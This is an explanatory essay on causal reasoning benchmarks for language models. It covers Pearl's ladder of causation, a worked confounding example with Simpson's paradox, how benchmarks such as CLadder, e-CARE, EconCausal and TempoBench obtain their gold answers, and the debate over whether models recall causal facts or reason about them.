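# Causal evaluation benchmarks for language models: how they are built and what they reveal about model reliability

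## What causal benchmarks ask, and the ideas they rest on

A causal benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that test whether a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can tell what causes what, what effect an action would have, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Each question or task, called an item, has a gold answer, which is the answer scored as correct. The score is usually the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold answer.

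*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together serve as a proxy for an ability nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the gold answer. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, and 41% used nothing else. Exact matching is objective and easy to apply, but it requires a single right answer that the testers already have, and this requirement can be hard to meet for causal questions.

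Researchers test language models on causal questions partly because many decisions depend on them. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, point to medicine, economics and public policy, where a wrong causal conclusion can look plausible. Their title refers to the standard example of correlation without causation, in which ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, add that a decision often depends on a particular case. For example, a model that helps with diagnosis would have to handle both the general fact that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and the question of whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer.

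There is also a theoretical reason to test models on causal questions. Most of these benchmarks draw on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued before the current generation of language models that learning patterns from data is not enough. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) held that a purely statistical system cannot even express a question such as "What if I make it happen?", let alone answer it. If he is right, causal items should expose a model that has only learned which words go together. Causal reasoning also has a worked-out formal theory, so a program can write thousands of items and compute their correct answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of the approach, though its own results show that such items can contain shortcuts, features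 that give away the answer without any causal reasoning.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, the rungs of a "ladder of causation".

The bottom rung is association, or what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy dental floss. We write this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. This probability alone doesn't show whether x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both.

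The middle rung, intervention, concerns the effects of actions, such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles the price. Past records may mislead because whatever caused earlier price rises, such as a shortage, may also have affected sales. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets the value of x rather than just observing it. A randomised trial estimates this probability directly because chance decides who gets the treatment.

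Counterfactuals, on the top rung, concern how a particular case with a known outcome would have turned out under different conditions. One example is how much Joe, who had two years of college and earns a certain salary, would earn if he had finished his degree. The general form is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that we observed x′ and y′. Lawyers use the same idea when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action.

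The ladder is a hierarchy in which anyone who can answer counterfactual questions about a system can also answer questions about interventions and associations in it, but the reverse is not true. Sales records alone, however many there are, cannot establish how a new price would affect sales. A trial cannot establish what would have happened to one of its patients on the other treatment because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run the experiment on the same person.

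### Graphs, equations and what to adjust for

An analyst has to add assumptions to get from a lower rung to a higher one. Analysts usually write these assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. For example, in a hospital where severity of illness affects who gets a treatment, and severity and treatment both affect recovery, the graph has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery and treatment → recovery. The missing arrows are also assumptions, in this case that recovery does not influence treatment and that nothing except severity influences both treatment and recovery.

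A structural causal model goes further. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition with four parts: background variables determined outside the model (such as luck, genes or the doctor's mood), the variables of interest, a function that sets each variable of interest from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The hospital example would have three functions, one each for severity, treatment and recovery. An intervention on treatment replaces its function with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

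Their dice game shows how intervening differs from observing. Someone rolls two dice and reports the sum and the difference. If you learn that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is zero. If the person instead writes down "2" for the sum regardless of the roll, the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six, because the sum has no effect on the difference.

Three positions in a causal graph recur in the benchmarks. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, the severity of an illness is a confounder if it affects both whether patients are treated and whether they recover. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If the treatment works by bringing down a fever, the fever is a mediator. A collider is a common effect of two variables. If everyone who was treated or is still ill attends a follow-up clinic, attendance is a collider of treatment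 and recovery.

An analyst who wants the whole effect of the treatment should compare patients of equal severity, but should not restrict the comparison to patients with equal fever afterwards or to people in the clinic. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains all three cases by paths in the graph. A back-door path connects treatment to outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, and it carries association that the treatment did not produce. Holding severity (the confounder) fixed blocks that path. Holding fever (the mediator) fixed blocks part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Holding clinic attendance (the collider) fixed opens a path that was closed. Every untreated patient in the clinic is there because they are still ill, so the recovery rate among the untreated is zero and the treatment looks far more effective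 than it is.

This is why "control for everything you have measured" is bad advice. It also makes collider items a useful test, because a model that has learned only to adjust for third variables will get the confounder items right and the collider items wrong.

Once the graph is drawn, the analyst can ask whether the available data would determine the causal quantity. Showing that they would is called identification, and computing the quantity from a sample is called estimation. Pearl describes algorithms that take a graph and a question and either return a formula or report that none exists under the stated assumptions.

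### One group of patients, three questions

Suppose half of the hospital's patients have severe cases and half have mild ones. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The records for a thousand patients look like this:

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
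| Severe, untreated | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The associational question is how recovery differs between patients who had the treatment and patients who did not. Of the 500 treated patients, 290 (58%) recovered, compared with 350 (70%) of the 500 untreated. These are the right figures for predicting whether a patient recovered if you know only whether they were treated, but they are badly misleading as a guide to treatment. Within each severity group, treated patients do better. They do worse overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

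For the intervention question, we want the recovery rate if the hospital treated everybody, and the rate if it treated nobody. Severity is the only confounder in the graph, so the back-door adjustment formula applies:

P(recovery | do(treatment = t)) = Σ_z P(recovery | treatment = t, severity = z) × P(severity = z)

The adjusted recovery rate is the average of the recovery rates at each level of severity, weighted by how common that level is among all patients. The raw comparison went wrong because it weighted the treated patients' rates by the mix of severity among the treated, and the untreated patients' rates by the mix among the untreated.

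- Treat everybody: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.
- Treat nobody: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

So the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, where the raw figures had it 12 points behind.

All of this depends on the graph. If doctors also considered age, and age affects recovery, the 15-point figure could be wrong, and nobody could tell from the table. Pearl discusses a graph of the same shape, with gender in place of severity, and notes that data on the three variables can neither support nor refute it. A fair benchmark item therefore has to state the graph or describe the case well enough for a careful reader to work it out.

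Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with natural resistance to the disease, who are also the people the drug helps. A model that had learned only to distrust favourable raw figures, or only to distrust unfavourable ones, would get one of these two cases wrong.

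Now take one severe patient who went untreated and did not recover. Would the treatment have worked? We can't simply use the 50% recovery rate of treated severe patients, because that group includes people who would have recovered without treatment, and we know this patient is not one of them.

The records never show the same person both with and without treatment, so they can't show which of four possible ways each severe patient would respond. The table gives the number of patients per hundred who would respond in each way in two different worlds.

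| Response of a severe patient | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30 | 0 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 20 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers in neither case | 50 | 20 |

In both worlds, 50 in 100 patients recover with treatment and 30 in 100 without, so both fit the hospital's records perfectly and would fit any trial the hospital could run. But the answer to the question about our patient is very different in each. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes three steps for working out a counterfactual: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to narrow down the background facts. An untreated patient who stayed ill either recovers only with treatment or never recovers, and each world has 70 such people. Action sets the treatment to "yes". Prediction then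 works out how many of the 70 recover, which is 20 in World A (29%) and 50 in World B (71%).

These two worlds are the extremes. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the quantity the probability of sufficiency and derive bounds for it. Write p₁ for the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ for the rate without. If nothing confounds the comparison, which in our graph holds among patients of equal severity, then

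max(0, p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.3, the bounds are 0.2/0.7 and 0.5/0.7. Tian and Pearl show that they are as tight as the assumptions permit, so narrowing them requires a further assumption rather than a bigger sample. If we assume the treatment never harms anyone, nobody can belong to the third kind in the table, only World A remains, and the answer is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. That assumption may well be reasonable for a particular drug, but justifying it takes knowledge of the drug beyond the recovery rates. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges using another kind of causal knowledge, incomplete causal graphs.

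Worlds A and B have the same causal graph and differ only in the function that determines recovery and the distribution of the background variables. This is why a counterfactual item generally needs a full structural causal model, while an intervention item can often be answered from a graph and some probabilities. If an item gave only the percentages above and asked for the chance that treatment would have saved this patient, it would have no single correct answer. A benchmark that listed one would be scoring models against an unstated assumption.

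### How general the gap between rungs is

The patient example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost every structural causal model, the facts on one rung do not determine the facts on the rung above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. If the outcome always equals the treatment, with no role for chance, experiments determine the counterfactuals as well.

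They also give a starker pair of models than Worlds A and B. In both, half of the patients get a treatment, half of all patients recover, and a perfect trial finds no effect. In one model the treatment does nothing for anyone. In the other it saves half of the patients who get it and kills the other half. A patient who had the treatment and died would certainly have died without it according to the first model, and would certainly have lived according to the second.

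Some scholars doubt whether the upper rungs are meaningful. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about counterfactuals. The objection has some force for benchmarks, because no experiment could check the gold answer to a counterfactual item about a real patient. It is weaker when the item includes a fully specified model, because the answer can then be calculated.

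The theorem concerns what follows from lower-rung data without further assumptions, so it does not prove that a language model must fail at causal questions. The text these models learn from contains claims from every rung, because it is full of reports of experiments, causal explanations and discussion of what might have happened. Many benchmark items also state the graph outright. Whether models use this information well has to be tested.

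### The forms that causal tests take

The simplest questions test recall, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, or whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. Du and colleagues report that Kıcıman and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer causal relations from variable names alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods. Such knowledge is useful, but Clarke and colleagues object that these tests don't separate causal knowledge from causal reasoning. A model that answers correctly may only have seen the answer in its training text.

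Testing deduction from stated premises is meant to avoid that problem. The item supplies the graph and the probabilities, and the model has to work out what follows. The best-known benchmark of this kind is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its generator, the program that writes the items, turns a formal causal problem into a short story with a yes-or-no question. The ten question types span Pearl's three rungs and include average treatment effects, back-door adjustment, collider bias and counterfactuals in deterministic models. Our hospital example would fit this format. Some versions replace the ordinary nouns with nonsense words so that medical knowledge doesn't help.

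Other tests put the premises in ordinary prose and leave out the numbers. *METER* (2026) has three levels modelled on the ladder. One of its intervention items concerns a procedure that reopens a blocked heart artery, and the model must reason from the procedure to the cleared blockage to the return of blood flow. Zhao and colleagues warn that "intervention" has a looser, textual sense in such work and does not mean changing the process that generates the data. Good results on the "intervention level" of two benchmarks may therefore reflect different skills.

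In the third form, the model must analyse a dataset, either by reading the raw figures or by writing code. Du and colleagues built a benchmark, CausalPitfalls, around mistakes that human analysts make, including Simpson's paradox. Each question comes in five versions. The easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest names only the treatment and the outcome, so the model must work out for itself that it should look for a confounder.

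Tasks that involve experiments also require the language model to decide which data to collect. In one suite of tasks from *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the language model manages a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls, and can run up to 15 experiments. A hidden structural causal model generates the result of every experiment and determines how well any proposed repair would work. The benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so general knowledge of greenhouses is a poor guide. The passive records may also be confounded or filtered, so the language model has to intervene to find out what the controls do.

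## Where the correct answers come from

Builders of causal benchmarks get their gold answers from five sources: human judgement, expert-drawn graphs, formal models, published studies and simulated worlds. The source affects how strongly a mismatch shows that the language model is wrong. An answer that contradicts a correct calculation is a mistake, but one that contradicts a crowd worker may be right.

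| Source | Why the answer counts as correct | What it assumes | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Annotators wrote or chose it | Readers share a sense of what causes what | Labour for every item | Badly written items, disputed labels |
| Expert graph | The graph has the arrow, or lacks it | The experts left nothing out | Scarce expertise, but one graph yields many items | "Cause" can mean direct or indirect cause |
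| Formal model | It follows by proof or calculation | The item states every premise it needs | A generator, then almost nothing per item | Hidden assumptions, poor translation into prose |
| Published study | Researchers measured and reported it | The study was sound and the item describes its setting well | Years of research, plus extraction | Extraction errors, effects that differ elsewhere |
| Simulated world | Running the simulation produces it | The simulation resembles whatever the score is supposed to be about | Building the world | Skills that work only inside it |

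### People's judgement

Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) recruited crowd workers to write the 21,324 questions in *e-CARE*, which are about everyday causes and effects. Each worker started from a general statement, such as that copper conducts heat well, invented a cause and an effect that the statement would explain, and then added a false alternative. In the copper question, Tom holds a copper block over a fire, and the model must choose between his fingers feeling burnt and the block staying the same.

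The gold answer is therefore the one the crowd worker intended. To check that other people would agree, the team gave 200 of the questions to new annotators, three per question, who could reject both options. Their answers matched the gold answer 92% of the time. If that rate holds for all 4,264 test questions, people would disagree with the gold answer on about 340 of them. A model that scores 97% may just be better than most people at guessing which answer the crowd workers intended.

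*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of the faulty items. In one, a woman sells rose seeds for a living, and the model must choose the cause. The gold answer is that Maria plants a lot of roses. The alternative is that the woman's husband expected her to get rich after she reported a great harvest. Neither clearly explains why she sells seeds, and the item doesn't establish that Maria is the same woman. In another, a man analyses some soil, and the possible effects are that he discovered many different elements or that "He did it." The second isn't an effect, so a model can answer correctly by elimination.

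Some of the dataset's gold explanations are also faulty. In one item, Mary sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he calls to comfort her. The explanation is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions, which is true but doesn't explain why he called. The writing procedure makes such faults likely, because workers received the explanation first and then had to invent an event to fit it. Volunteers judged 89.5% of a sample of explanations valid.

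Better workers would fix the rose seeds item, but some labels would still be open to dispute. Yang and colleagues reproduce an item from another dataset in which a factory suspends a woman, who returns with a gun, kills two people and injures a third. The question is whether there is a causal relationship between the suspension and the injury, and the gold answer is yes. Someone who thinks the only real cause was her own decision to shoot could answer no without misreading the story.

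### Expert graphs and indirect causes

Taking answers from a causal graph drawn by specialists requires less work per question, because each pair of variables can become a question. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) uses six published graphs, the largest of which has 186 variables, giving 34,410 ordered pairs. The correct answer for a pair is "yes" if an arrow runs from the first variable to the second, and "no" if not.

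This rule causes trouble with chains. Suppose the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. Yang and colleagues point out that when a model is asked whether A causes C, "yes" is defensible because A affects C through B, and "no" is defensible because no arrow runs directly from A to C. A model that uses "cause" in its ordinary sense will answer "yes" and be marked wrong if the scorer counts only direct arrows.

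Kumar and colleagues deal with this by asking whether A *directly* causes C. In their example, exposure to a virus leads to infection, which leads to a positive test, so exposure is only an indirect cause of the test result. They tested 12 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The models labeled 40.0% of the indirect pairs as direct, along with 36.0% of the pairs whose arrow in the causal graph runs the other way and 28.2% of the other pairs without an arrow. The 40.0% would have been correct if the question had been "Does A cause C?"

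Whether one variable "directly" causes another depends on which variables the graph contains. If we add "virus in the nose" between infection and the test, infection is no longer a direct cause of the positive result, although the disease hasn't changed. A fair item therefore has to list the other variables in the graph. Yang and colleagues suggest asking for all the arrows among A, B and C together.

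Experts can also leave out links that a knowledgeable reader would expect. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example from Alarm, a widely used medical network. Alarm has no causal relationship between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up enough oxygen. But a kinked tube impairs ventilation, so a reader could reasonably suspect an indirect effect. On the Alarm questions, the study's language model correctly judged whether a relationship existed only 52.2% of the time, and we can't tell from the score alone how many of the answers marked wrong involved omissions like this one.

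If the model has to draw a graph itself, part of its score depends on a judgement about whether its variables are the same as the experts', even when the gold graph is fixed. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) grades matches between arrows as strong, weak or absent, and records whether the model's concept is broader or narrower than the original.

### Published findings

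A benchmark can take its correct answers from published studies in which researchers tried to measure an effect. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) does this for economics and finance, starting from 5,006 working papers that later appeared in eight leading journals. Each item gives a treatment, an outcome and a description of the setting, and the model must predict whether the study found a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect or mixed results. The correct answer follows the analysis that the study's authors preferred.

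The team used language models for almost all the reading. They ran GPT-5 mini on each paper three times and kept a treatment-outcome pair only if it appeared in at least two of the runs. Further steps removed theoretical papers and added a description of each finding's setting. Three other models then scored every finding from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including whether the sign was right and whether the paper made a causal claim. A finding needed an average of at least 2 on every criterion and a total of at least 15 out of 18. This last filter removed 27.3% of the candidates. The 2026 revision of the benchmark has 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

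Three economics professors, two of them among the benchmark's authors, checked 206 findings. They approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter. Most of the faults did not concern the sign, which scored at least 2 out of 3 in 97.6% of the whole sample. The gold answers therefore seem to match what the papers report, but the benchmark rests on the assumption that the papers themselves are right.

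Of the 19 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash did best on the basic task in economics, with 83.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in finance, with 83.1%. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the three critics, so it helped choose the items it was tested on. The 19 models did far worse on findings of no significant effect, averaging 19.2%. I would not read this purely as a failure of causal reasoning, because whether an effect reaches significance depends partly on sample size, which a short description of the setting may not include.

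The economists found the questions hard too. In a small trial with ten questions per task, they got 35.6% right in economics and 70.0% in finance. The proprietary models averaged 55.8% and 91.7% on the same questions.

To test whether an effect found in one place would hold in another, Lee and colleagues matched 415 pairs of comparable findings from different studies. One pair matches a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, with a study of CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange. The labels differed in 124 pairs (30%), and in 50 of those the effect was positive in one study and negative in the other. These figures don't estimate how often economic effects fail to carry over, because a language model judged which findings were comparable, only 17 pairs remain under the strictest matching, and some of the differences may come from research design rather than setting.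 But they are reason enough not to assume that a published effect has the same sign everywhere.

The team then tested whether models make that mistake. They asked 19 models for the sign in the second study, giving them no example, an unrelated finding, or the matched finding from the first study. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Pairs | No example | Unrelated finding | Matched finding |
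|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign in both studies (291) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Different signs (124) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

The matched finding raised scores when the two studies agreed and lowered them when they didn't. The unrelated finding lowered scores by about four points in both rows, so extra text alone can't explain the pattern. The models relied on the first study even where its result did not apply. Overall, they averaged 74.8% with the matched finding, while copying its sign would have scored 70.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled by the matched finding much less than the other models were, scoring 80.6% on the pairs that differed.

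Another drawback of published answers is that they may be in a model's training data. Average accuracy was 72.2% on 101 pairs whose second paper came out after August 2025, so memory of the papers probably doesn't account for most of the score.

### Calculated and simulated answers

An answer derived from a formal causal model doesn't depend on trusting an annotator or a study. Once the item states the graph and the probabilities, as in the hospital example, the answer can be calculated. CLadder and Corr2Cause both derive their answers from formal models. Corr2Cause gives a language model a list of correlations and tests whether it can infer what they imply about causes.

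The weak points are the premises and the wording. As with the untreated patient, an item that leaves out a necessary assumption has no single correct answer, even if its generator calculates one. Yang and colleagues raise a related doubt about CLadder, whose prompts include an instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world. A model may not follow that instruction and may instead answer from facts about the real world. The answer would then be wrong for the item even if it were true in reality.

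In a simulated world such as ACED's, the correct answer is whatever the simulation produces, and the model under test doesn't see the equations. The answer is exact, but ACED's greenhouse has randomly assigned controls and doesn't represent a real greenhouse, so a model's success there isn't evidence that it knows anything about plants.

### When the facts are clear and the cause is not

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about actual causation, the question of which events brought about a particular outcome.

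Suppose a patient's oxygen supply fails and a nurse switches on a spare. An automatic system would have done the same two seconds later, but her action stopped it from starting. Most people would say that she caused the patient's survival, even though the patient would have survived without her. Philosophers call this pre-emption: one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. The simple counterfactual test fails in such cases because it counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it.

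Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned neuron diagrams into a test. These diagrams show units that switch one another on or off. In the standard case of pre-emption, C switches on D, which switches on E. A would switch on B, which would also switch on E, but C blocks B. They give the model these rules in words, tell it that C and A both occur, and ask whether E occurs and what caused it. The answer they count as correct is C and D, since A is only a backup.

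The gold answers for diagrams from a reference book by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall are the ones the book treats as intuitive. Vervoort and Nikolaev relied on their own intuitions for the rest. They also devised a definition that yields all the gold answers. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if Y would not occur without X, provided that whatever X was blocking on other routes to Y stays blocked. For example, if C blocks another route to E through B, then C is a cause of E if removing C while keeping B blocked would prevent E. They found this definition by testing candidates on the same diagrams, so its fit with the gold answers is not independent evidence that those answers are correct.

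Another diagram shows how the correct answer depends on the definition of a cause. C starts a process that threatens to prevent E, but also switches on D, which stops the threat. Separately, A brings about E. The gold answer is that A and D are causes of E but C is not, because E would have happened without C. But C caused D, so anyone who believes that a cause of a cause is itself a cause would include C and be marked wrong.

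On 25 diagrams, GPT-4 gave 13 fully correct answers and GPT-3.5 gave one. When Vervoort and Nikolaev asked only for the earliest causes, and for short answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right, 9 partly right and 2 wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 got 10 fully right and 15 partly right. Gemini therefore ranks first unless partly right answers also count as correct. In one further case, Paul and Hall reach no final verdict, and the new definition would have to be changed to count C as a cause. Vervoort and Nikolaev still mark GPT-4's answer, C, as correct.

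*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) takes its correct answers from computation rather than intuition. Its items describe a machine that moves between states according to its inputs and gives an output at each step. One example is a program that handles proposed code changes. On day one, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the change moves to review. Both inputs are necessary, because the program would have put the change on hold if either had been missing. On day two, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither input affects what happens next, because only one move is possible from the review state.

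An algorithm finds the correct answer by reversing each candidate condition in turn and rerunning the machine. If the output changes, the condition was necessary. The algorithm then reduces the result to a minimal set. This procedure uses a version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation, which is clear enough for most cases.

Pre-emption shows that this method also involves a choice. Suppose we write the first neuron diagram as a machine with C and A as inputs and E as the output. E still occurs if we reverse only C or only A, so a procedure that reverses one input at a time finds neither necessary. The paper's formal definition requires a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output and whose alteration could change it. Only C and A together satisfy that. But the paper's scoring notes treat interchangeable inputs as alternative answers, which suggests that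 either C or A would be accepted. None of these approaches gives C alone, the answer that Vervoort and Nikolaev count as correct.

This seems to matter little for the TempoBench scores. Holzer and colleagues rescored 76 sets of results to accept every recorded alternative, and no score rose by more than 2.6 points. They also tell the models exactly which counterfactual criterion to apply, whereas models taking the neuron-diagram test are asked only for "the cause(s)". Stating the criterion is better practice because it turns a philosophical dispute into a question with a definite answer.

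The models still did badly at identifying which inputs were necessary. DeepSeek R1 predicted the machine's behaviour correctly on 96.0% of steps, but on the steps where at least one input was necessary, it identified exactly the right inputs only 32.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% and 32.8% on the same two measures. Among models without extended reasoning, more than 94% of the wrong answers included unnecessary inputs. Often the model had copied the whole condition for the machine's move, as DeepSeek V3.2 did on 73.9% of the steps with a necessary input.

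When Holzer and colleagues showed DeepSeek V3.2 only a quarter of the machine's possible moves, the model's accuracy at predicting behaviour fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but its accuracy at finding necessary inputs fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. This suggests that the model had not been finding necessary inputs by testing alternatives against the rules, since hiding most of the rules should then have reduced its accuracy much more.

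### Certainty against relevance

TempoBench can be this precise because its machines are fully known. Holzer and colleagues note that real incidents, such as a company's software failure, have no minimal cause that anyone can verify. Yet these are the cases people want help with. A hospital choosing a treatment first needs to know whether severity is the only confounder, but a benchmark item that supplies the causal graph already includes that information.

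Even putting a formal problem into ordinary prose can change it. In a small case study, Holzer and colleagues retold one attribution task as a story, and accuracy fell from 7 out of 8 to 3 out of 8. The story gave identical outputs different names, which made it harder to see that they were the same.

A poor score on the formal items can't be blamed on the answer key, so it is good evidence that a model can't carry out that kind of deduction. It is much weaker evidence that the model's advice on a familiar medical question will be wrong, because people make sound causal judgements every day without being able to solve such puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that most humans would also fail to work out causes from bare statements about a handful of lettered variables.

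Real-world items test something closer to that advice, but their answer keys are less certain. Experimental findings are probably the best compromise, because the answer comes from an actual intervention. They work best when the item is about the setting of the experiment. If it is about a different place or population, the correct answer requires a second study, and a disagreement between the two studies may reflect a real difference in the effect, a difference in method, or chance.

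## Recalling causal facts and reasoning about causes

Causal knowledge consists of stored facts about what causes what. For example, anyone who has read that air gets colder with altitude can say that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Causal reasoning means deriving a conclusion that isn't already stored, as when we worked out that treating everybody in the hospital would raise the recovery rate by 15 points.

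A language model can reach the same answer to a causal question by recalling it from its training text or by reasoning it out. To tell which the model did, testers would need to know what was in that text, and for most models only the developer knows.

Causal benchmarks can be sorted by how well a hypothetical lookup table would do on them. The table would hold every published causal claim and could match a question to a claim in different words, but it would derive nothing. It would still do very well on questions such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it would pass most of EconCausal, whose answers all come from published papers. It would fail on items whose facts exist nowhere else, such as the nonsense-word versions of CLadder, TempoBench's state machines and ACED's greenhouse with its randomly assigned controls.

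Expert graphs fall in between. The table would contain many of the arrows, but also "exposure to the virus causes positive tests", which is wrong if the question is about direct causes. It would also have few entries for pairs with no causal relation, because people seldom publish the claim that one thing does not cause another. Zhao and colleagues review work in which GPT models often found causal relations where there were none. They suggest a similar explanation, that this may happen because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely say that two events are unrelated.

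A language model can do more than the table, because it can combine facts. If it has learned that altitude lowers temperature and that cold shortens the growing season, it may work out that mountain crops have less time to ripen. But books also state that conclusion, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model inferred it or recalled it.

### The early tests

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) dates from 2011 and has 1,000 questions about everyday events. Each question describes an event and gives two possible causes or effects, and the task is to choose the more plausible one. A question in this style might describe a wet pavement and give overnight rain and a street lamp coming on as the possible causes.

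Statisticians originally collected the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature, to test whether an algorithm could tell cause from effect using only the measurements. Researchers who give the pairs to language models supply the variables' names instead of the measurements.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues did this in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) collects scores from their study and one other. The table shows accuracy in per cent, including for pairs of variables from nerve pain diagnosis.

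| System | Tübingen pairs | Nerve pain | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNL-MLP (measurements only) | 75.0 | – | – |
| Mosaic (measurements only) | 83.3 | – | – |
| text-davinci-002 | 79.0 | 51.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 71.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.0 | 78.4 | 98.1 |

GPT-4 beat the better of the two statistical methods by almost 13 points on the Tübingen pairs. But the statistical methods weren't given the words "altitude" and "temperature", which are enough for anyone who knows some geography to answer correctly. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced GPT-4's score of 96% and calls the task "relation retrieval", which seems right.

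Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the dataset. They gave the models the row number and variable names from the file that describes the pairs, and asked for the remaining columns. GPT-4 filled in 61% of the missing cells correctly and got 25% of the rows entirely right. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 58% and 19%. So the dataset was probably in the training text.

According to the survey, memorisation made only a marginal difference to performance, since the models' accuracy was much higher than their recall of the file. I don't think this follows, because a model that can't reproduce a row may still remember that altitude affects temperature, which it could have learned from thousands of other texts. The test detects contamination, meaning that the benchmark itself was in the training data, but it can't show whether a model that passes has reasoned.

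### The "causal parrots" argument

The best-known argument that language models only recall causal facts comes from Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Observational data alone cannot settle questions about interventions. This is the causal hierarchy theorem.
2. Language models learn from text rather than physical measurements, and they contain no explicit causal assumptions.
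3. Some of the text states causal facts that people have already discovered.
4. A model can therefore answer a causal question by learning which statements usually go with it.
5. Whenever a model answers correctly, this is how it does so.

Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that step 5 is a conjecture. Step 4 relies on their idea of a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables are causal facts about another such model.

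Their example starts from the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per capita. A plausible explanation is that wealth increases both.

The meta SCM for this example has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of wealth, chocolate and laureates. Anyone who observes that value can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and can conclude that handing out chocolate would not produce more laureates. A system trained only on observed text can get around the theorem in the same way, by using a written description of the causal graph to answer a question about intervening on countries.

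To prove the conjecture, researchers would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text, show that repeating those facts minimises the model's training error, and show that models do give them as answers. Zečević and colleagues thought only the last was feasible, so they tested that. But a model that reasoned well would also give correct causal facts as answers, so this evidence can't distinguish reasoning from recitation.

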